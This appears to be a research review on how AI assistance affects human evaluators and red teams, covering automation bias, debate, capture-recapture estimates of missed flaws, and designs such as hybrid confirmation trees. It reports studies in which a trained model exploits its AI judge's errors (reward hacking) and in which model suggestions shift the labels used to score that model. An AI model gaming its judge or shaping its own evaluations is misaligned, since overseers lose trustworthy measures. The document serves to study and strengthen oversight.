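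The result is encouraging for human oversight because it suggests that practice can build judgment, even in a pool where many people have worked with an AI assistant. But it doesn't show how repeated advice affected them. Raters could have taken part in several experiments, with and without help, and they had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The better raters may also have been more likely to return. Nobody compared people who always had the assistant with people who never did, so the average could have risen whether repeated advice sped up the improvement or slowed it down.

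### How often do people catch what the AI misses?

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a much more varied set of questions to look for ones that the AI gets wrong and people get right. The 1,886 questions covered expert knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

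The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items. Excluding one set of questions that was too easy for the AI, the AI got 68.9% right and the human majority 49.9%. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have reached about 78%. The best rule Xu and colleagues found reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone, and the study was too small to distinguish that from no gain. The rule gained so little mainly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

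Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 items where the AI had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points, not statistically significant, where it was wrong. About two thirds of the improvement came from people accepting correct answers. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but where the AI was wrong, people did no worse than before. The assistance did not clearly help them on those items, which is a less serious problem than the one in the DeepMind study. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

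An AI that helps evaluators by organising their work can mislead them. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on long documents but did not improve the detection of deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, it produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the other AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

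This matters because people could help most with detecting deception. They were better at noticing manipulation and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. However, the participants were not experts, and trained evaluators might catch more. A stronger model might also miss fewer of the problems that people could catch.

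### A case where the gains outweighed the errors

A study of legal work found a more favourable result. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court may grant without hearing the other side. Court staff first have to check that the request meets several requirements, such as having documents that prove the date of the last payment. In Los Angeles, they spend about four minutes on each case, and a typical file is 55 pages long.

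In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues had 66 law students review default judgments and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested a verdict on each requirement and linked it to the relevant passage in the file. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time.

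Students with the AI assistant accepted some wrong suggestions that unaided students would have avoided, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. When checking the date of the last payment, unaided students were right in 78% of reviews, the assistant alone in 87% and students with the assistant in 88%. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were small and could be due to chance.

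These students also saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, which caused over-reliance in the DeepMind study. The results probably differ because this assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement, whereas the DeepMind groups worked on sentences chosen because the AI's confidence in them was low. The students could also check a suggestion by reading one highlighted passage.

Most requirements in these cases were met, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers find defects. Requests for more money than the original claim allowed occurred in 18 of 204 reviews, and students caught 11 of them without the assistant and 17 with it. In 11 reviews, the case had a flaw serious enough to rule out a judgment. Students caught 8 of these flaws without the assistant and 9 with it. They caught 13 of 19 problems with the debtor's address without the assistant and 12 with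 it. These numbers are small, but there is no sign that the assistant made students miss more defects overall. Each student worked for a single session, so the study can't show whether they would keep opening the cited passages after months of mostly correct suggestions.

### Does hearing both sides help?

Debate might reduce over-reliance because the judge always hears a case against the wrong answer. The strongest recent evidence with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or consulting a single copy. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

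The improvement after debate was statistically significant. The comparison with consultancy is less convincing, because the debate group started about 10 points lower and finished only 9 points higher. With around 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, that final gap could be due to chance. The consultant also defended the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which such a method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

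The same experiment tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a different question on the same subject. The participants given this task were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, so it is unclear whether a debate teaches people anything they can use on the next item.

In the DeepMind study, showing raters two opposing sets of AI reasoning did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help them. Raters may have ignored the reasoning, since this display had twice as much text as any other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already had views about COVID-19. After a debate, people were right on 70.1% of claims, while AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs were right on 78.5%.

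Tests with AI judges suggest why debate sometimes fails. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. One message from the critic helped as much as a full debate. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic was present.

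*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a critic who correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge rejected the objection because, it wrote, the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such case. Human judges could make the same mistake if they weigh the two sides' arguments without looking at the answer itself.

### Judging research proposals

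Many oversight decisions have no correct answer, unlike questions about facts, programs or court files, and on one such task people still do better than models. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used the scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals, where the task is to pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

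The test measures agreement with experts, not which proposal would lead to better research. Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs with a clear preference, which favours the humans. But if expert opinion is the best standard available, researchers who adopted a model's preferences would be making their own judgment worse, and they would have no answer key to show them that.

Discussion seems to have improved the human ratings. Researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, compared with 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with members of a different discussion pair, so the increase is not simply due to people giving in to their partner. Part of the increase comes from leaving out less confident preferences.

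### When influenced ratings become training data

If raters consulted the model, its advice influenced the data that developers use to test and train it, and the model scores better because that data is closer to its own answers. The evaluators described earlier correctly rated an answer 40 out of 100, then moved to 56 because their assistant rated it 80. Measured against 56, the assistant's error appears to be 24 points instead of 40, while a rival model that correctly gives 40 appears to be off by 16. If the evaluators had moved more than halfway toward the assistant's rating, the rival would look worse than the assistant.

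Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 participants to label the themes in quotations from community discussions and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. Those participants often accepted the suggestions, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels. They felt more confident than participants without suggestions but did not work faster. When the researchers used the resulting labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The experiment shows that a model can score better when its suggestions influence the people who write the answer key, though the task was too subjective to establish whether the new labels were worse.

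Training adds a further risk, because a model can learn whatever its judge wrongly rewards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. As training went on, the judge approved more of the model's solutions while fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms, because long ones swayed the judge too easily. The judge was a fixed AI model, so it had not picked up its weaknesses from the model being trained, as a human evaluator might.

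| Link in the chain | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| A model's suggestions change people's ratings | Yes, with human raters (Schroeder and colleagues; Jain and colleagues) |
| The changed ratings make the model look better | Yes, with human raters (Schroeder and colleagues) |
| Training teaches a model to exploit its judge's errors | Yes, but with an AI judge (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Training on ratings that a model has influenced strengthens that influence | Not in these studies |
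| The retrained model changes people's ratings again, and the cycle continues | Not in these studies |

The whole cycle may not make errors grow. Suppose developers retrain the assistant after each round to reproduce the evaluators' average rating exactly. The evaluators' own evidence still supports a rating of 40, and the assistant still starts at 80.

| How evaluators respond | Assistant's score after one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
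|---|---|---|---|
| They move 40% of the way to the assistant, and their first judgments stay at 40 | 56 | 46 | 40 |
| They move 40% of the way, and their first judgments also drift 20% of the way each round | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| They copy the assistant | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the first row, the evaluators gradually correct the assistant even though it influences every rating they give. In the second row, a quarter of the assistant's original error becomes permanent, and the evaluators and the assistant eventually fully agree on the wrong score. The example assumes that training copies the ratings faithfully. The network that Glickman and Sharot trained exaggerated the bias in its human labels. If the assistant's training did the same, the error could shrink more slowly or even grow.

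## Does consulting a model narrow what red teams find?

Red teamers, unlike evaluators rating an existing answer, have to think of failures that nobody has listed, so they can't tell which ideas are missing. If everyone on a team starts by asking the same model what to test, they may all look for the same failures and miss others. No published study appears to have measured how repeatedly consulting a model affects red teamers, so the evidence comes from related tasks, mainly brainstorming and searching for software bugs.

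Red teamers decide where to look and how serious each finding is. Judging seriousness is much like rating, so the earlier results on advice apply fairly directly. A model's opinion can sway that judgment, but a second person can reassess it because the finding is on record. A bad decision about where to look leaves no such record. If no one tests how a chatbot answers in Welsh, for example, reviewers have no Welsh answers to check.

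If a model wrongly calls a red team's first finding in an area minor, the team may stop searching there and miss worse flaws.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Software engineers borrowed a method from wildlife biology, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws they have missed. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. If few animals in the second sample are marked, the population must be large. When two teams test software, a flaw that both find counts as a recapture.

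Suppose the first team finds n1 flaws, the second finds n2, and m flaws are on both lists. If the teams search independently, the share of the second team's flaws that the first team also found (m/n2) should be about the same as the share of all flaws that the first team found (n1/total). Rearranging gives

estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

If a system has 100 flaws and two teams working independently find 40 each, they will share about 16. If a model instead leads both teams to the same 30 flaws, and each finds 10 more among the other 70, they will share the 30 plus one or two others. The last column of the table assumes that the model also saves time, so each team finds 20 more instead of 10.

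| | Independent, 40 flaws each | Same model, 40 each | Same model, 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both teams | 16 | 31 | 36 |
| Found by at least one team | 64 | 49 | 64 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 51 | 70 |
| Flaws the teams think they missed | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| Flaws they actually missed | 36 | 51 | 36 |

In the middle column, the teams find fewer flaws and believe they have found nearly all of them. In the last column, the model makes each team a quarter more productive. Together, these teams find as many flaws as the independent teams, but they still think they missed only 6 when they missed 36.

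A large overlap doesn't prove that a model caused it, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If each team had a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 27.5% chance of finding each of the other 80, both would again find about 40. About 22 of those would be the same, giving an estimated total of 72, even if neither team had consulted a model.

Even when human inspectors work separately, therefore, estimates of what they have missed tend to be too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared such estimates with the known number of flaws in documents inspected by software professionals at NASA. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the capture-recapture method was accurate enough, and the underestimate could be substantial. *Estimating the number of undetected software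 errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) proposed a version that uses the correlations between inspectors instead of assuming independence. If red teamers all consulted the same model, that would add to the existing tendency to underestimate what was missed.

In an older approach, which needs only one team, the employer plants known flaws and counts how many the team finds. If the team finds 8 of 20 planted flaws and 40 real ones, there are probably about 100 real flaws in total. But planted flaws are often easier to find than natural ones, an objection that Briand and colleagues trace to earlier work on software reliability. If the employer asked a model for flaws to plant, a team that consulted the same model could find them even more easily.

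### Bug hunters who find the same bugs

The clearest sign of a shared starting point in real work comes from Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle its security reports, said that the security list went from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by April 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct. Tarreau also began to see duplicates every day, with two people reporting the same bug after using the same or slightly different AI tools. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complaining of "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

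*Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as public knowledge, because several researchers tend to find such bugs around the same time, "often on the same day".

Some of this duplication would have happened anyway, because when reports become 20 times as frequent, the number of pairs that could match rises about 400-fold. Correct reports have also increased greatly, so the duplicates don't show that people are finding fewer bugs in total. The same guide calls AI an efficient way to find bugs "in rarely explored areas". The Linux experience suggests that AI can widen a search overall while each extra searcher adds less than before.

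Overlap in what red teams find can be useful if attackers use the same tools, since developers most urgently need to fix the bugs that every tool finds. It is less useful against an attacker who thinks of something the tools don't suggest.

According to the guide, many AI-written reports also misjudge how serious a problem is. They are wrong about what the kernel is supposed to protect against, and they list theoretical consequences at length. Maintainers can correct this because they have the report in front of them, but doing so takes time.

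### Do AI suggestions make people's ideas more alike?

Experiments on creative work have measured variety directly. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some people received story ideas from a language model before writing. Readers rated their stories as more creative than those written without the model's ideas, but the stories were also more similar to one another. In the same way, every member of a red team could be pleased with a model's ideas while the team as a whole tries a narrower range of attacks.

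Later work mostly agrees. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that ideas people produced with AI were 0.86 standard deviations less varied, although only six results from 1,017 participants measured variety. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis with the most extreme figure. When people designed a toy, a task the reanalysis identified as an extreme case, only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT were unlike any other, compared with 100% of the human ideas.

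The effect depends on what the AI contributes. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received an AI's suggestions for both the metaphor and its explanation, and some invented the metaphor themselves and then got the AI's help explaining it. The table shows how similar in meaning each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, as measured by computer. Higher numbers mean less variety.

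| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Variety fell when the AI supplied the ideas and barely changed when people supplied their own. Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. With AI suggestions, that difference was no longer detectable, though the experiment was too imprecise to show that it had shrunk. Employers who recruit red teamers from many backgrounds, hoping they will think of different failures, could lose some of that benefit if everyone starts from a model's suggestions.

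When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the group that had used AI only to word the explanations also produced less varied work than the group without AI. Uniform wording may be harmless in metaphors, but it might hide failures in red teaming, because the system under test can respond differently to two requests with the same meaning.

Individual writers still had a reason to use the AI's ideas, because independent raters generally scored the resulting metaphors higher. A red teamer who is paid by the number of findings has a similar incentive to ask the model first, even if the team would find more if its members started separately.

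### Five days with ChatGPT

Only one of these experiments comes close to testing repeated use. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days. Everyone worked without ChatGPT the day before, the day after and about a month later. One task was to list unusual uses for an everyday object.

On the first day, ideas were about as similar to one another in the ChatGPT group (0.35) as in the other group (0.36). While students had ChatGPT, their ideas were more creative than the other group's but also more alike. The creativity advantage disappeared when they lost access to ChatGPT, but at the follow-up a month later, their ideas were still more alike than the other group's (0.39 against 0.33).

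If red teamers respond as these students did, taking the model away for an important test would not immediately restore the variety of their ideas. But the evidence is thin, because the final test used only one object, a sponge, and had about 30 students in each group. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT on their own during the month. And they had no expertise in the task, whereas experienced red teamers can draw on ideas from past work.

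### When a model widens the search

Other experiments found that AI ideas increased variety. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, had more than 800 people suggest a creative use for an object after seeing examples. Some saw only earlier participants' ideas, while others saw a few or many ideas from ChatGPT mixed in. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but no more creative.

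The results may differ because the comparison groups did. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, people without AI started from nothing, but here they started from one another's ideas, which are also a shared starting point. ChatGPT added ideas from outside the group. By this reasoning, a model could help a red team that has been reworking the same list of known failures for months, and harm one whose members would otherwise start separately.

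*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) also supports mixing people and models. In a guessing game, people made more unique guesses when AI players were present. Groups of people and AI did better than groups that combined two models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1.

The most direct evidence from red teamers comes from *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a small study of eleven people who test AI systems for a living. They first wrote test requests by hand, then tried an automated tool built on fixed categories, and finally spent about half an hour with a tool that rewrote requests in the voice of a character they had described. All of them were surprised by some of the results and said they would not have thought of those directions themselves. Several found that the tool's suggestions helped them escape repetitive ideas even when they did not follow those suggestions.

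People also limit their own searches. Some participants held back from sensitive topics when writing as themselves but felt freer writing as an invented character. A tool that makes such topics easier to test could expose failures that an unaided team would miss.

But these results concern what each person found new. Deng and colleagues did not test whether the tool led different people to the same new ideas, as it did for the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Everyone also used the tools in the same order, so practice may explain part of the benefit, and no group worked without AI. Deng and colleagues call for studies that follow testers over repeated sessions. To show whether the model narrows what red teams find, such a study would have to count the distinct flaws that a whole group finds with and without it.

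### Comparing human and automated red teams

Automated red teaming, in which a model generates the tests, can run far more tests than people can and spares them from reading harmful material. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that human testers can overlook whole types of attack, and favours combining automation with human oversight.

It is hard to establish whether people or automated methods cover more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that people in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so the average person is a poor benchmark. Automated methods may also make many times more attempts than people, which makes a count of attempts misleading.

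Success rates do not measure coverage either. *OpenRT* (2026) scored many automated methods for variety, and the scores ranged from almost zero to above 0.8. One low-variety method succeeded in 97.5% of its attempts against a recent model, and a high-variety one in 11%. In 1,000 attempts, the first method could succeed 975 times by exploiting a single flaw, while the second could find up to 110 different flaws. Red teamers who choose an assistant by its success rate could therefore get one that keeps finding the same weakness.

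Automated red-teaming methods can also produce a narrower range of attacks over time. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' outputs become less varied when developers train them on human feedback or on their own narrowed output. It argues for tracking the range of attacks as well as how often they succeed.

One response is to have a model play many different people. In tests without human red teamers, Deng and colleagues found that adding invented everyday users to an automated method raised its variety score from 0.59 to 0.67. Simulated people are still a poor replacement for real ones, at least in creative writing. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of their participants, and every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set. The best model's metaphors were about 75% as varied as those of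 people working without AI.

### How independent are outside testers?

Developers invite outside testers partly to get a view that their own staff lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes independent evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised companies that write and grade their own tests, and argued that outsiders can bring more breadth and independence.

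These arguments mostly concern who does the testing and who controls it. A firm can be financially independent of a developer and still take its ideas from that developer's model. If two outside firms both do this, their agreement that few flaws remain is weak evidence, like the estimate of 51 in the example. The risk may be greatest when testers consult the model they are testing, since a model that doesn't recognise a kind of failure is unlikely to suggest looking for it.

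Sprague (2026) warns in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who hunt for bugs with the same models will share the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which connects businesses with human bug hunters, and so has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument still fits the duplicate reports that Linux developers describe.

Using a different company's model may help less than it once did. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to open-ended tasks from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and measured the difference in meaning between answers from different companies' models. For unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For a broader set of real users' requests, it fell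 less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Neither task involved looking for flaws, so two companies' models may still suggest quite different tests.

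## Which working methods keep human judgment independent?

An employer can limit a model's influence on evaluators by controlling when they see its verdict, how often they see it, or whether they see it at all. Researchers have tested several ways to protect an evaluator's answer on a single item from the model's influence, but they have done much less to test ways of detecting or preventing changes in evaluators' judgment over months of use.

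| Method | What it protects | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI judge separately, and a second person breaks ties | Every human judgment on the item | Extra judgments on about a fifth to a half of items | Reanalysis of existing data, no live trial |
| Person answers before seeing advice | The first answer to the item | Time, and some good advice rejected | Several experiments, mixed results |
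| AI shows evidence but no verdict | The final answer when the AI is wrong | Less help when the AI is right | One detailed study |
| Prompt feedback on correct answers | The sense of when to trust the AI | Someone has to establish the answers | Short experiments |
| Regular unaided test items with known answers | Nothing directly, but they can reveal drift and lost skill | Time, and a supply of new items | Proposal |
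| Reserved evaluators who never consult the model | The judgment of that group | Slower work, and hard to enforce | Proposal |
| Rotation between aided and unaided work | Practice, and time for drift to fade | No assistance for part of the time | Proposal, with indirect evidence |

### Judging separately

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI each judge an item without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among all three, but the second person only has to judge the items in dispute.

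*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a majority vote of three people. On six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments.

A second paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the tree against the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and one person decides. It reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, including dermatologists and doctors who perform colonoscopies, and simulated the tree by combining the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of unaided people. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

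Explaining the AI's advice seldom closed the gap. Berger and colleagues examined 16 further conditions with explanations, and the tree was clearly more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

The tiebreaker's skill also mattered in the other datasets. In the five where the same people had worked with and without advice, the tree was 1 to 3 points less accurate than advice when the tiebreaker came from the weakest third, and 6 to 17 points more accurate when the tiebreaker came from the strongest third. An employer with a few excellent evaluators should therefore save them for breaking ties.

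However, nobody in these datasets followed the tree while working. In a real team, the first evaluator might take less care because the AI is also checking. The second evaluator would know that the first evaluator and the AI had disagreed, and might find out or guess which answer was the AI's. To keep the second judgment independent, the employer would have to hide this information or mix in items on which the first evaluator and the AI agreed.

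### Why advice does worse on average

People settle disagreements with the AI differently under the two methods. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. So under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

Berger and colleagues describe this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The hit rate is the share of correct contradicting advice that people accept (34%), and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong contradicting advice that they accept (20%). If H is the accuracy of each person, A is the accuracy of the AI, and all errors are independent, then

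tree accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × H + (1 − H) × A × H

advice accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − H) × A × hit rate

In each formula, the first term covers items that the first person and the AI both get right, the second covers items that only that person gets right, and the third covers items that only the AI gets right. The advice formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

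Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. The tree is then right 82.6% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168). With the hit and false-alarm rates above, people who take the AI's advice are right 75.4% of the time (0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082), which is worse than the AI alone. The three terms in each sum cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right at first, where only the person is, and where only the AI is.

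The model separates two possible reasons for the poor result. People may be bad at telling right advice from wrong advice, or they may be too reluctant to take any advice. The standard measures are

discrimination (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means people accept wrong advice as readily as right advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting advice. People accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so they were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept either.

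The people in the example would be more accurate on average if they were more willing to take advice, but they still would not match the tree's 82.6%. With a d′ of 0.43, they could reach at most about 80.4%, and only by accepting 93% of the correct advice that contradicts them and 85% of the wrong advice. If they stayed as reluctant to take advice as they are, their d′ would have to rise to about 1.6 to match the tree.

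### When the job is to catch the AI's errors

The tree is more accurate on average, but it has a serious weakness for oversight. When the AI is wrong, the tree reaches the correct answer only if the first and second person are both right, which happens 49% of the time in the example (0.7 × 0.7). An advised person gets 56% of these items right (0.7 × 0.8), and an unaided person gets 70%.

The table applies this to 1,000 items, of which the AI gets 200 wrong. The last row replaces the second person with an expert who is right 95% of the time.

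| Method | Correct final answers | AI's mistakes caught (of 200) | AI's correct verdicts overturned (of 800) | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One unaided person | 700 | 140 | 240 | 1,000 |
| One person with advice | 754 | 112 | 158 | 1,000 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 826 | 98 | 72 | 1,380 |
| Tree with expert tiebreaker | 921 | 133 | 12 | 1,380 |

The ordinary tree produces the most correct answers of the first four methods, mainly because it overturns fewer of the AI's correct verdicts. But it catches fewer of the AI's mistakes than an advised or unaided person does. Advised people would catch even fewer, only 21 of the 200, if they became as willing to accept advice as their average accuracy required.

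The real data show the same pattern. The tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate than them, and 17 points less accurate than unaided people, when the AI was wrong. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Compared with advised people, it gained about 8 correct answers per 100 items where the AI was right and lost about 2.7 where the AI was wrong. If letting an AI mistake through does more than about three times as much harm as overturning a correct verdict, advice would have been the better method.

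Judging separately also did not make people's errors independent of the AI's. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the person only 47% of the time. With that figure instead of 70%, the tree in the example would catch 66 mistakes rather than 98. Berger and colleagues' first paper shows mathematically that the tree helps less as human and AI decisions become more correlated. Evaluators who had come to judge more like the model would agree with more of its mistakes, and the tree would not send those items to a tiebreaker.

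Another problem is that, when people are right 70% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. An AI that is right 95% of the time would do better alone. The reason to keep people involved would then be to catch the AI's remaining mistakes, but the tree would miss about half of them.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between oversight that detects an AI's errors and the more demanding goal of having people and AI together outperform either alone. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an employer may reasonably accept lower average accuracy to catch more of the dangerous mistakes.

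An employer can treat disagreement as a reason to investigate rather than as a tied vote. In the example, the expert tiebreaker catches 133 mistakes instead of 98, but can't catch the 60 that the first evaluator also makes. If two people judge every item separately and an expert reviews it whenever either disagrees with the AI, the expert will see 182 of the 200 mistakes and catch about 173. This takes a lot of work, with 2,000 ordinary judgments and 590 expert reviews, 408 of them on items the AI got right, so an employer might do it only where a missed mistake could do great harm.

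### Answering before seeing the advice

A method that takes less work is to have evaluators record their own answer before they see the assistant's verdict. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people stop and think as they make a decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so that they could suggest a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

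| | Correct, all items | Correct, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click (combined) | 57% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers on items where the AI was wrong, with no detectable loss in overall accuracy. But people who used them still did much worse on those items than people without AI. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a short delay.

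Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Evaluators who choose their own tools may therefore pick the ones that protect them least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much friction can tire people, lower their performance and reduce their trust in the AI.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues with 150 people. Compared with those who saw the AI's advice first, those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people's judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They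 failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. An employer should therefore test the method on its own task.

The effort required to disagree may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. An evaluator who can approve a verdict with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it has a reason to approve, even after recording a different answer.

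Recording a first answer also lets the employer count how often wrong advice replaces a correct judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this count as a more precise measure of automation bias, because it leaves out errors that people would have made anyway.

However, answering first does not prevent drift. In Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment, participants answered first on every trial, and their first answers still moved towards the AI's. Answering first keeps the AI's current verdict from influencing the evaluator's first answer, but the hundreds of verdicts the evaluator has already seen can still influence it. Unlike answering first, the hybrid confirmation tree does not require the employer to show evaluators the AI's verdict. If an employer reveals it afterwards, for example to explain a disagreement, the same drift could begin.

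### Unaided test items with known answers

An employer could detect drift in evaluators' judgment by regularly having them assess items without the assistant and comparing their answers with known correct ones. In the colonoscopy study, the evidence of lost skill came from ordinary patients, whose number and mix changed over time. A fixed supply of comparable test items would avoid that problem.

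An evaluator's overall accuracy can rise while their ability to catch the assistant's mistakes falls, so the test must include enough items that the assistant gets wrong. If it is wrong on 5% of items, a random set of 100 will contain only about five mistakes. The employer should add more, mixed with items the assistant gets right, so that evaluators don't learn to expect a mistake in every test item.

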